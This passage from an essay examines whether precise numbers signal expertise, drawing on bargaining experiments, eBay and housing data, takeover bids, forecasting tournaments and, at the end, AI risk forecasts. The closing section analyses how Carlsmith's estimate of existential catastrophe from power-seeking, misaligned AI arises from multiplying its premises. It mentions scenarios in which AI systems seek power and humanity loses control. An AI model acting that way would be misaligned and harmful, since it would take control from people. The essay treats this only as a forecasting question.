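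Precise offers also didn't deter Thorsteinson's participants from negotiating. In the first study, 49 percent of those with a precise offer said they would ask for more, compared with 29 percent of those with a round one. In the third, precision made people more likely to negotiate only if they had read about the tactic. The business students in *Too precise to pursue* could choose someone else to bargain with, whereas Thorsteinson's participants already had a job offer and could only accept it or ask for more. A precise number may therefore drive people away only when they can bargain with someone else.

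Experiments by Kimbrough, Porter and Schneider challenge the idea that the effects of precise numbers depend on what people think of the speaker. The researchers found that the effect of precise offers on counteroffers was not robust when participants had money at stake. It disappeared in a two-person bargaining game where, in theory, precise and round offers could have worked as signals. But it returned when a random device, which had no knowledge to signal, generated the opening offers. The researchers suggest that an opening offer works as a reference point that changes which counteroffers seem acceptable.

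That is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Schwarz's finding that a precise price from a computer had no reliable effect. But people were bargaining in one study and estimating a retailer's costs in the other, so the digits in a price may influence a counteroffer without changing what anyone believes. If so, the competence account could be right about estimates and advice even if it only partly explains bargaining.

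### Listeners who distrust confidence

Research on advice has found that more reflective people also react against apparent certainty. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath measured how readily people question their first impressions, using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. Less reflective people followed the confidence heuristic and rated highly confident forecasters as more expert than moderately confident ones, while more reflective people did the opposite. The pattern held when people judged a single forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, on subjects including financial advice and sports results.

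These experiments varied the forecasters' confidence, not the number of digits. The findings would apply to precision only if reflective people take extra digits as a sign of high confidence and distrust them for the same reason, which the experiments did not test.

The reflective participants stopped marking confidence down when the situation suggested that the outcome was fairly certain. They seem to have asked whether anyone could be so sure, much as a professional negotiator might ask whether anyone could value a house to the cent. By the same logic, a reflective reader might accept 37.4 percent as the share of voters in a completed count but distrust it as the chance of a war.

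Advisers who made several predictions also seemed more expert when they were surer of some than of others, and they could gain credibility by lowering their average confidence if they also varied it more. A forecaster who gives every probability to one decimal place, whatever the evidence, doesn't vary her precision in this way. Rounding some forecasts more coarsely than others might make her seem more discerning, but testing this would require an experiment that varies the number of digits while keeping confidence the same.

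## What market records show

When people set their own prices, most choose round ones. Mason and colleagues reviewed 356 opening offers that executives and business students made in classroom negotiations. Of these, 48 percent had a single significant digit, such as $500, and 49 percent had two, such as $9,200. None was exact to the dollar. The researchers also found that fewer than 2 percent of 1,511 homes listed on the property website Zillow in four American cities had asking prices exact to the dollar.

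Small investors also favour round numbers, although they can trade shares to the cent. *The Allure of Round Number Prices for Individual Investors* (Bloomfield, Chin and Craig, 2024) examined 134 million trades and found that whole-dollar prices were more than three times as common as expected.

A precise price is noticeable because it departs from this custom. A buyer who has seen twenty houses priced in whole thousands may wonder why the next seller wants $412,365. Such a price would attract less attention in the three very competitive American housing markets that Leib and colleagues examined, where 21 percent of the 3,969 homes in their sample had prices exact to the nearest ten dollars or better.

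Most laboratory experiments suggest that precise prices get better offers, yet so few sellers use them. Sellers may not know about the advantage, or round prices may have a benefit that doesn't appear in the experiments.

### Round prices on eBay

*On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) studied millions of negotiations on eBay, where sellers can post a price and invite buyers to offer less. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 percent lower than items at nearby prices, but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell.

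An earlier draft, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015), uses data on 10.5 million listings of collectibles, such as coins and toys, priced between $50 and $550. The table compares round prices with what the researchers would expect from nearby prices.

| Asking price | First offer | Sale price | Wait for first offer | Wait for sale | Chance of sale within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5.37 lower | $5.58 lower | 11.0 days shorter | 13.8 days shorter | 4.8 points higher |
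| $300 | $18.74 lower | $17.04 lower | 9.9 days shorter | 11.2 days shorter | 4.1 points higher |
| $500 | $39.43 lower | $35.76 lower | 9.4 days shorter | 10.3 days shorter | 3.1 points higher |

Only about 20 percent of listings sold, so a rise of 4.8 percentage points makes a sale about a quarter more likely.

Backus and colleagues explain this with a theory of "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify, such as a seller's claim that he wants "forty-two dollars and not a penny less". If talking tough always helped, every seller would do it and buyers would ignore them all. Such talk can be credible only if some sellers would rather look weak. On this theory, eager sellers choose round prices to hint that they will take less, and in return they sell sooner.

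For the theory to be right, each kind of seller has to be better off with the price they choose, a condition called incentive compatibility. This requires a trade-off between price and the chance of a sale, which the table shows. Sale prices averaged about 79 percent of asking prices, so for a rough calculation, suppose a seller asking just over $100 has a 20 percent chance of getting $79. Asking exactly $100 gives her a 24.8 percent chance of getting about $73.40. The two prices are equally good if she values the unsold item at about $50. She does better with the round price if she values it at less, such as $30, and with the precise price if she values it at more, such as $70.

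Eager sellers also have to choose different prices from patient ones, which the researchers call sorting. They tested this by comparing how sellers responded to offers that were the same fraction of the asking price. Sellers with round asking prices were more likely to accept, and they asked for less when they made a counteroffer.

Finally, buyers' beliefs have to reflect the difference. Backus and colleagues couldn't ask buyers what they thought, so they looked at clicks on eBay's search results, which showed little more than a title, a small photograph and the price. Items listed at $100 appeared in fewer searches but got about 0.65 more views a day than expected, a large increase given that the average listing got 2.1. Buyers of items listed at $100, $200 or $300 were also slightly less likely to pay the full price than buyers of items listed at nearby prices. There was no clear difference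 at $400 or $500. Backus and Tadelis (2020) acknowledge in a later summary, *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, that the evidence on beliefs is less direct than the rest.

### Separating the price from the item

Sellers might use round prices for worse items, which would attract lower offers even if buyers ignored the roundness of the price. Comparing items listed at $100 with items listed a few dollars away helps rule this out, because quality should change little over such a small range. But the comparison doesn't help if sellers of damaged goods are especially likely to ask exactly $100.

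The researchers used listings from eBay's British site that American buyers could also see. An item listed at £100 appeared in American search results in dollars, at a converted price that was almost never round. Buyers in both countries saw the same photographs and description, so any flaw in the item should have put off both groups. Among 2.3 million offers on about 600,000 listings, a round price in pounds lowered British offers by £2.21 more than American ones at £100, and by £15.33 more at £500.

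As a share of the asking price, these differences are roughly 40 to 70 percent as large as the effects in the main data. Americans saw the price in pounds once they opened a listing, so the comparison may understate the effect of roundness. Differences between items may also explain part of the original result.

Comparing listings by the same seller gives a similar result. In one version of the analysis, the reduction in first offers at $100 shrank from $4.84 to $1.19 when the researchers controlled for the seller and the type of item. At $500, it fell only from $31.02 to $23.97. Much of the apparent effect at $100 may therefore come from who sells at that price and what they sell, but the effect at $500 is harder to explain that way.

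Prices from $99 to $99.99 had much the same effect as $100. A price of $99.99 has four significant figures, but shops use such prices so often that it doesn't suggest the seller studied the item closely. The effect seems to depend on whether a price is conventional, which its number of digits doesn't show.

### Eager or badly informed?

The eBay results suggest another explanation for the low offers that round prices attract. The competence account holds that buyers offer less because the seller doesn't seem to know what the item is worth, but under the eagerness account the seller may know its value and want to sell quickly. If so, a round price can be a sensible choice, and advice to avoid round prices would hurt sellers who care more about a quick sale than a slightly higher price.

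The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they make many of the same predictions. Buyers might click on a round price because they hope to find a seller who doesn't know what she has. An uninformed seller might also accept a low offer more readily, since she has no firm valuation to defend. Backus and colleagues reply that sellers who don't know an item's value should wait to see what offers come in, but the round-price sellers settled sooner. They also found that experienced sellers used round prices, and that their discount was even larger. The second argument is stronger, because eBay's most experienced sellers are unlikely to be the ones who know least about prices.

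Both accounts can be true, even of the same seller. Someone clearing out a relative's house may know little about old coins and also want to sell them quickly. The eBay results are also consistent with experiments in which precise offers made people seem better informed, since a buyer can think that a seller who asks for $103 is both knowledgeable and in no hurry.

Eagerness to make a deal can't explain how readers respond to forecasts, because an economist who gives a 40 percent chance of recession isn't hinting that she would settle for 35. She also has less to lose by giving a falsely precise number than an eager eBay seller, who could lose a sale by asking for $103 to look tough.

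### House sales

Studies of house sales disagree about whether precise asking prices raise sale prices. *The Price Precision Effect* reports that buyers in two American markets, which Leib and colleagues identify as Long Island and South Florida, paid more when the asking price was more precise. Kolenda's marketing guide, *Be Precise With Large Prices*, gives the sample as 27,000 sales. Backus and colleagues also analysed Illinois sales from 1992 to 2002, treating multiples of $50,000 as round prices. In Amsterdam, however, Leib and colleagues found that homes with rounder asking prices sold for more.

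| Market | Sales | Comparison | Sale price with the rounder asking price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Island | Part of the 27,000 | Each extra zero at the end | 0.17% lower (about $1,004) |
| South Florida | Part of the 27,000 | Each extra zero at the end | 0.09% lower (about $293) |
| Illinois | 35,808 | Multiples of $50,000 against other prices | 0.15% lower (about $600) |
| Amsterdam, homes sold above the asking price | 5,713 | Each extra zero at the end | 0.6% higher (about €2,099) |

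The conflict comes from market conditions. In 2017, 71 percent of the Amsterdam homes in the data sold for more than the asking price. In Leib and colleagues' apartment experiment, precise prices also hurt sellers when buyers usually bid above the asking price, because offers stayed closer to it. For Amsterdam homes that sold below the asking price, the researchers report that the effect reversed. But their estimates imply a fall of only about 0.1 percent for each extra zero, and they advise caution because these homes were fewer and more expensive.

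All these effects are small, and they depend on what the researchers control for. In Amsterdam, each extra zero was associated with a sale price about 7 percent higher before any adjustment, mainly because expensive homes tend to have rounder prices. Controlling for features such as size, district, age and the estate agency reduced the difference to 1.3 percent, and also controlling for the asking price reduced it to 0.6 percent. In Illinois, the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers compared homes sold by the same agent.

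The pattern that Leib and colleagues attribute to buyers' reactions could also arise if buyers ignored the digits entirely. Well-informed sellers may both name more precise prices and better predict what their homes will fetch. Precisely priced homes would then sell closer to their asking prices, whether above or below. The experiment by Leib and colleagues makes it likely that buyers do react, but we can't tell from the sales data how much of the 0.6 percent comes from those reactions.

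Eagerness could also explain the Amsterdam result. If round prices attract more viewers, as they did on eBay, more people may bid against one another and push the price up. Testing this would require records of viewings and losing bids.

### Takeover bids

Bidders for companies use round numbers too, even though they have professional advisers and a lot of money at stake. *Initial Offer Precision and M&A Outcomes* (Hukkanen and Keloharju, 2018) examined 1,889 cash bids for listed American companies between 1985 and 2015. Nearly half of the bids were a whole number of dollars per share, and only 18 percent were not a multiple of 25 cents.

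First bidders won 85 percent of the time when they priced their bids more finely than to the quarter-dollar, compared with 69 percent when they bid a multiple of $5. The gap was about nine percentage points after controls for factors such as the size of the deal and whether the bid was hostile. In the 267 completed deals where the price changed, it rose by an average of 5 percent after the finer bids and 16 percent after multiples of $5. *Unravelling Bidding Strategies in M&A Transactions* (Boone, 2024) also found that target companies were more likely to accept precise first bids.

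In *Round-Number Bidding as an M&A Strategy*, Du and Lieberman (2023) complicate this result by separating bids with a round price per share, such as $20, from bids with a round total, such as $120 million. They analysed 11,328 bids made between 1981 and 2017. The table gives their estimates for cash bids for listed companies, comparing each kind of round bid with bids that were not round in that way.

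| Outcome | Round total | Round price per share |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the deal | 15 days shorter | 6 days longer |
| Chance of a rival bid | 5 points lower | Higher |
| Chance that the bidder withdraws | No clear difference | 6 points higher |
| Chance that the bidder raises the offer | 6 points higher | Slightly higher |

Bidders who rounded the total seem to have been eager, since they paid more and finished sooner. Bidders who rounded the price per share did worse on every measure, as we would expect if the target company thought them badly informed. So both accounts may apply within the same market. Only about 6 percent of these cash bids (roughly 160) had a round total, so the evidence for eagerness comes from few deals. Du and Lieberman also can't explain how a target company would know whether a round number meant eagerness or poor information, and they suspect that many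 of the bidders rounded because they were unsure of the company's value. Bids for private companies, which have no share price to consult, were round much more often (46 percent of cash bids).

Hukkanen and Keloharju don't claim that precision caused the better results across all bidders. A bidder who has studied a company closely may offer a more precise price and also choose a target that is likely to accept. The researchers got similar results for hostile bids, where the two sides had probably not talked beforehand. That makes private negotiations an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences in how much the bidders knew.

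### What the other side believed

eBay clicks and completed sales don't show whether a buyer thought the seller was knowledgeable, eager or stubborn. A buyer who avoids a precise price may expect an inflexible seller, as people did in the experiments on choosing whom to bargain with, or may prefer a cheaper item. Researchers would need to ask buyers what they think of the seller when they first see the price, before the outcome of the negotiation affects their opinion.

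Hukkanen and Keloharju asked ten people with experience of investment banking whether they would advise a client to offer $15.00 or $15.20 per share. The question was about making bids rather than receiving them. Five preferred the round bid because it was customary, two had no preference and three preferred the precise one. Only one felt strongly that the precise bid was better. He thought a round bid would suggest that the bidder had no good idea of the right price and that the price was open to negotiation.

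## Whether precise numbers come from better-informed people

The banker who most favoured a precise bid assumed that bidders with a good idea of the right price name exact figures. Takeover records can't show whether he was right, because nobody can look up what a company was really worth. Researchers have instead studied quizzes, forecasting tournaments and earnings forecasts, where they can compare each number with the correct figure.

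### Answers from memory

None of the correct answers in Welsh and colleagues' memory test ended in zero, but 410 of the 800 answers people gave did. Welsh and colleagues tested whether the rounder answers were less accurate, using the number of zeros at the end of each answer to measure its precision. The correlation between each person's precision and accuracy averaged 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.27.

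Precision still correlated with accuracy when the researchers held confidence statistically constant, at an average of 0.18 among people who varied their precision. Both relationships are weak, though precision predicted accuracy much better in a pilot study in which 36 students answered harder questions without studying the facts first. Precision correlated with accuracy at 0.51 in that study, compared with 0.12 for confidence.

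In the main study, these correlations compare each person's answers with one another. Someone who hears a single number from a stranger has to compare people instead. In that comparison, the seven people who always answered to the last digit did worse, missing by an average of 23.3 percent, while everyone else missed by 12.6 percent. Seven people are too few to prove much, but they seem to have typed arbitrary digits when they couldn't remember the real ones. An exact figure is therefore better evidence of knowledge when it comes from someone known to round when unsure.

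### Accurate or informative

People also give exact figures because vague ones are of little use. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) described this as a trade-off, since a coarser estimate is more likely to be right but gives the listener less information. In the $22.5 billion example, most listeners gave up some accuracy for more information.

Yaniv and Foster (1997) studied this trade-off in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* by giving 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions and letting them choose how precisely to answer. For example, a student could date the first transatlantic flight to a century, a decade or a single year. If the students had used the finest scale every time, only about 5 percent of their answers would have been right. But when they chose that scale, they were right 56 percent of the time, about as often as on most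 of the coarser scales. They mostly saved exact answers for questions they knew something about, and the competence account depends on speakers doing this.

Still, nearly half of those exact answers were wrong. Another 43 students were asked for ranges that they were 95 percent sure contained the truth, but only 43 percent of the ranges did. The median student would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95 percent. Yaniv and Foster suggest treating the width of a range as a guide to the size of the likely error, since the two were usually similar.

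Part of this overconfidence may come from taking round numbers too literally. Welsh and colleagues reanalyzed 80 percent ranges from 123 petroleum professionals. Only 42 percent of the ranges had contained the true value, and nearly all had round endpoints. When the researchers treated those endpoints as approximate, using the half-unit convention, the share rose to 51 percent. Widening the ranges could only help, so a rise was expected, but its size suggests that some of the professionals were less overconfident than they had seemed.

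The trade-off is hardest for people who know very little, because any answer they could be confident in would be too vague to be useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that such people often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified, even though they could be as vague as they liked. Allowing them to answer "don't know" let them avoid both kinds of answer. An expert on a panel or in a survey may not have that option.

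### What rounding costs

Suppose the true chance of a recession is 37 percent and the economist says 40. Forecasting researchers often measure the loss of accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 37 percent scores (1 − 0.37)² = 0.3969 if the recession comes and 0.37² = 0.1369 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.37 × 0.3969 + 0.63 × 0.1369 = 0.2331.

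For a forecast of 40 percent, the same calculation gives 0.2340, so rounding worsens the expected score by 0.0009, or 0.03². In general, if the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is due to chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong.

Rounding to the nearest ten moves a forecast by up to five points and adds an average penalty of about 0.0008. A forecaster whose probabilities are typically off by ten points is penalized about 0.01, twelve times as much. For probabilities in the middle of the scale, a forecaster's knowledge therefore affects her score far more than rounding does.

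But rounding doesn't usually improve a poor forecast either. If the rounding error is unrelated to the forecaster's other errors, it adds the same 0.0008 on average, however bad the forecaster is. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the idea that only the best forecasters lose accuracy by rounding. It also points out that rounding errors carry over into later calculations. If someone estimating the value of famine prevention rounds a 12 percent risk to 10, every figure that depends on it will be a sixth too low.

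A loss of 0.0009 is also very hard to detect. The expected advantage of saying 37 would reach twice its standard error only after about 4,100 independent events.

Rare events are different, especially under the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the penalty is −ln(*p*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The table shows how much rounding adds to the expected penalty under each scoring rule.

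| True probability | Stated probability | Added Brier penalty | Added logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 40% | 0.0009 | 0.0019 |
| 0.4% | 1% | 0.000036 | 0.0024 |
| 0.4% | 0% | 0.000016 | Infinite |

The Brier score is almost the same for a forecast of 0.4 percent as for a forecast of zero. But under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, and a true probability of 0.4 percent means a 1 in 250 chance that it will.

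The logarithmic score better reflects what matters for some decisions. If a precaution would prevent a loss of $1 million, it is worth up to $4,000 when the chance of the loss is 0.4 percent and up to $10,000 when the chance is 1 percent. Rounding 0.4 percent to the nearest whole percent gives zero, which would make the precaution seem worthless.

### A geopolitical forecasting tournament

These calculations assume that the forecaster knows the true probability. To test whether real forecasters' digits carry information, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. The forecasts came from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, with 380 questions on events such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. When people chose their own numbers, 49 percent of their forecasts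 were multiples of ten and 25 percent were other multiples of five.

The researchers sorted the forecasts into two, three or seven bins, to match how intelligence analysts express uncertainty, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a standard list of terms from "remote" to "almost certain". A forecast of 37 percent becomes 25 percent with two bins, 50 percent with three and about 36 percent with seven.

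The table gives the median increase in the Brier score across questions.

| Forecasters | Median original score | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.121 | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.162 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.100 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Better forecasters lost more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded. The percentage losses for superforecasters look large partly because their original scores were so low (lower is better). If a superforecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance and it doesn't happen, rounding the forecast to 7 percent, the middle of the lowest of seven bins, makes the score about twelve times worse but raises it by only about 0.005.

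When forecasts were rounded into seven bins, superforecasters' average loss was 86 percent for forecasts in the lowest and highest bins but 2 percent for those near even odds. However, rounding everyone's most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median Brier score, because many people had been too sure and rounding moved their forecasts away from 0 and 100 percent. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent made up 19 percent of the total, and the researchers had to change them to 1 and 99 percent to use the logarithmic score.

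Precision helped across regions and topics. For each question, the researchers found the smallest number of bins at which rounding no longer caused a statistically detectable loss. The average was 6.1 bins, and 42 percent of questions needed more than seven.

They did the same for individual forecasters. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide, which is close to rounding to the nearest ten. This is strong evidence that "40 percent" is more useful than "probably not", but not that 37 percent is more useful than 40. The test could easily have missed such a small difference, so the last digit may still have carried some information.

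Among forecasters with similar overall accuracy, effort and training, those who used multiples of ten less often did not need more probability bins to preserve their accuracy. People who used finer numbers therefore weren't necessarily better at making fine distinctions. Working in a team and an hour of training did help people make them, while education and numeracy made no clear difference.

### Recession forecasts and company earnings

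The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists how likely American output is to fall in each of the coming quarters, and they answer with probabilities like the 37 percent in the recession example. Clements (2021), in *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, found that more than half of their answers for the current quarter were multiples of ten. Of the 36 economists who had answered most often, 22 gave rounded forecasts that were significantly less accurate than their other forecasts.

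Forecasts of a zero chance that output would fall account for part of that result. These forecasts were mostly right, and Clements counted them as unrounded because they usually reflect a well-founded belief. When he counted them as rounded, fewer than half as many economists showed a significant difference.

He also simulated economists who used their information well and then rounded their answers, and found that rounding reduced their accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The real economists had more to gain from using their own information better, since a simple model based on their growth forecasts beat their stated probabilities in 27 of the 36 cases, often by more than 10 percent. Round probabilities seem to be a sign of weaker forecasts, but rounding causes little of the weakness.

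Stock analysts who round their forecasts also tend to be less accurate. Herrmann and Thomas (2005), in *Rounding of Analyst Forecasts*, found that analysts who rounded a company's earnings per share to the nearest five cents seemed less informed and put in less effort. Accuracy fell further as the rounding became coarser, up to a whole dollar. According to Accounting Today's *Study Finds Bias in Stock Analysts' Rounded Forecasts*, later research by Dechow and You found that rounded forecasts were more optimistic and, for companies earning between $1 and $10 a share, about 40 percent more inaccurate.

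However, whether analysts rounded their earnings forecasts depended more on the company than on the analyst. Dechow and You (2012), in *Analysts' motives for rounding EPS forecasts*, argue that analysts put less effort into companies that bring their employers little business, and so are less sure of the exact penny. A round forecast may therefore come from a capable analyst who put little work into that company. Company managers know far more than outsiders, but they round about as often as analysts do, according to a research summary from HKUST (2011), a university in Hong Kong. Their rounded forecasts are also less accurate and more optimistic than their other forecasts.

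The evidence so far suggests that listeners are right to prefer precise numbers. But Dong, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Overprecise forecasts* that analysts can be too precise. They examined 389,467 earnings forecasts from 1986 to 2015 and picked out the 5 percent with more decimal places than was usual for the same company and year. In 2015, for example, 17 of the 20 analysts covering the agricultural company Monsanto gave two decimal places and the other three gave three.

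The forecasts with extra digits were slightly less accurate. After controls, they scored 0.018 lower on a scale from 0 for the least accurate analyst covering a company to 1 for the most accurate. Rounding off the extra digits didn't remove the difference, so the digits indicated worse forecasting but didn't cause it. Analysts with two years' experience added extra digits to 6.8 percent of their forecasts, compared with 1.2 percent for those with 23 years' experience. Dong and colleagues think beginners trust their financial models too much.

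Analysts whose forecasts are either rounder or more precise than their colleagues' tend to be less accurate. Investors seem to partly recognise this, since share prices react less to forecasts with more digits than usual, but they still react more than the accuracy of those forecasts warrants. Estate agents similarly preferred moderately precise house prices to very round or very precise ones.

### Numbers to inform, words to persuade

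*Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) found that people with a reason to persuade were more likely to avoid numbers, even though exact figures sound authoritative. In the first of two experiments, senders saw the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and described it to a receiver, who had to guess the chance. Each sender wrote one message with a number, such as "66 percent", and one with a word, such as "probable", then chose which they would rather send.

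Some senders earned more if the receiver guessed accurately, and others if the guess was high or low.

| What the sender wanted | Preferred a word to a number | Preferred a ten-point range to a number |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | 14% | 22% |
| A high guess | 35% | 51% |
| A low guess | 40% | 54% |

In the second experiment, academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. The researchers were 29 percentage points more likely to choose words rather than numbers because of incentives to persuade.

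Thaler and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. Someone who knows the chance is 61 percent would be lying if he said 66, but he can say "probable" and hope that the receiver guesses too high. When senders wanted a high guess, the median number they gave was exactly right, but the median word was 15 points too high, judging by what the senders themselves thought the words meant. A minority lied with numbers, and about a tenth of those who wanted a high guess overstated the chance by more than 50 points.

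A number is therefore only weak evidence of honesty. Most senders who wanted to persuade still chose numbers, so if half of all senders wanted to persuade, a receiver who got a number could be only about 58 percent sure that the sender wanted an accurate guess.

The experiment also doesn't rule out that speakers add digits to impress. The senders earned nothing for seeming knowledgeable, and they could see the true chance on a slider. A consultant who hopes to be hired again wants to seem knowledgeable, though she may have no wish to push her client's estimate up or down. If she says 37 percent when she has only a rough idea, it isn't an obvious lie, because nobody knows the true figure. The senders' preference for ranges over exact numbers suggests that people avoid precision when they want to move someone's estimate, but no sender had to choose between a precise number like 37 percent and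 a round one like 40 percent.

### Distant events without feedback

Each question in the tournament concerned a single event, such as one country's election, and the forecasters' probabilities still contained information that coarser ones lacked. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the view that one-off events don't have probabilities. People who doubt forecasts of such events sometimes argue for this view, which Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes.

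A more serious problem is that the forecasters in these studies soon learned how they had done. The average tournament forecast was only 76 days ahead, and Friedman and colleagues note that they can't tell from their data how precision relates to accuracy over several years. Within the tournament, precision was about as valuable in longer forecasts as in shorter ones. Among Clements's economists, it seemed to matter less further ahead. Rounded forecasts were significantly worse for 22 of the 36 economists when they forecast the current quarter, but for only 10 when they forecast a year ahead.

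Feedback probably helps make precision informative. Analysts find out every year how far off they were, and the more experienced ones add fewer unnecessary digits. They may have learned from their mistakes, or the most careless may have left the profession. Neither can happen if forecasters retire before the outcome is known.

Slow feedback also gives speakers more reason to use exact numbers. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can tell at once whether an estimate is informative, but have to wait to find out whether it is accurate. Someone who gives an exact forecast for 2100 gets credit now for being informative and will probably never face a penalty for being wrong. The worked example about informed speakers depended on uninformed people rounding most of the time, and they have less reason to round when feedback is this slow.

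One remedy would be to check how many digits a forecaster's past record supports. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, an online essay, proposes calculating the point beyond which further digits are only noise. The calculation needs many forecasts with known outcomes, so for someone predicting events decades away, it would have to use short-term questions. A forecaster who can distinguish a 30 percent chance from a 40 percent chance in next month's elections may not be able to do so for events in the next century.

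## Where the digits in AI forecasts come from

Nobody can yet score AI forecasts for 2050 or 2100, but it is often possible to trace where their digits came from. Many published figures about AI contain digits that nobody deliberately chose over the neighboring values. They come from averaging other people's round answers, multiplying guesses, fitting a curve or running a simulation, and sometimes a reporter picks the more precise of two available figures. A listener who hears "37 percent" may nonetheless assume that the speaker considered 36 and 38 and rejected them.

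### Averages of round answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Three of the survey questions were about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| What the question asked about | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% | 16.2% |
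| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Probably nobody answered 16.2. If nine people say 5 percent and a tenth says 50, the mean is 9.5, and the decimal comes from dividing by ten. The gap between the mean and the median is more informative than the decimal because it shows that a minority gave much higher answers than the rest.

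The wording also mattered more than the decimals. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second question should have drawn lower answers than the first, but it drew higher ones. Wording affected timelines even more. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the equivalent date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116.

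Medians are usually round because the median is the middle person's answer. With an even number of people, though, it is halfway between the two middle answers. If those were 0.25 and 0.5 percent, the median would be 0.375, which rounds to 0.38. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent. The AI experts' median was 3 percent, about eight times as high. Changing the last digit of 0.38 by one would change the estimate by less than 3 percent.

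The institute's 2026 surveys have the same imbalance. The experts' 0.08 percent chance of mass deaths by 2030 rose more than twelvefold when they assumed rapid instead of slow progress, and the middle half of the forecast reported as 2050 spanned 26 years. In these cases, most of the digits came from the averaging and from the people who published the averages.

### Multiplying six guesses

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He broke the catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

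| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.52% |
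| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.41% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.14% |

Carlsmith's inputs are all multiples of 5 percent, so the decimals in their exact product, 5.1376 percent, come from the multiplication. Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 percent.

Even the 5 depends on small choices. The next table varies the third and fifth premises by ten points either way and keeps the other four fixed.

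| | Fifth premise 30% | Fifth premise 40% | Fifth premise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third premise 30% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| Third premise 40% | 3.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Third premise 50% | 4.8% | 6.4% | 8.0% |

Few people could explain why they would give the third premise 40 percent rather than 50, yet changing both premises moves the answer from 2.9 to 8.0 percent. Rounding alone could also change the answer. If each 65 means anything from 62.5 to 67.5, and the other estimates are rounded the same way, the product lies between 3.9 and 6.6 percent.

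In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. That is higher than any figure in the table, and he gave it as a lower bound with no decimals.

### A trend that doubles every 3.6 months

The trend that AI forecasters watch most closely comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 percent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

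An estimate from a fitted curve can be given to any number of digits. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives GPT-5's time horizon as "around 2 hours and 17 minutes". But METR (2026) had already re-estimated it in January at 3 hours 34 minutes, using a revised set of tasks, with a confidence interval from just under two hours to eight hours.

METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly redrawing tasks and test runs at random from its data and refitting the curve each time. This measures sampling error, which comes from having a limited number of cases and shrinks as that number grows. Model error comes from wrong assumptions, such as the wrong kind of curve or tasks that don't represent real work, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it.

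The January revision gives some idea of its size. METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated how many days the horizon took to double. The table gives the confidence intervals in brackets where METR published them.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
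| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

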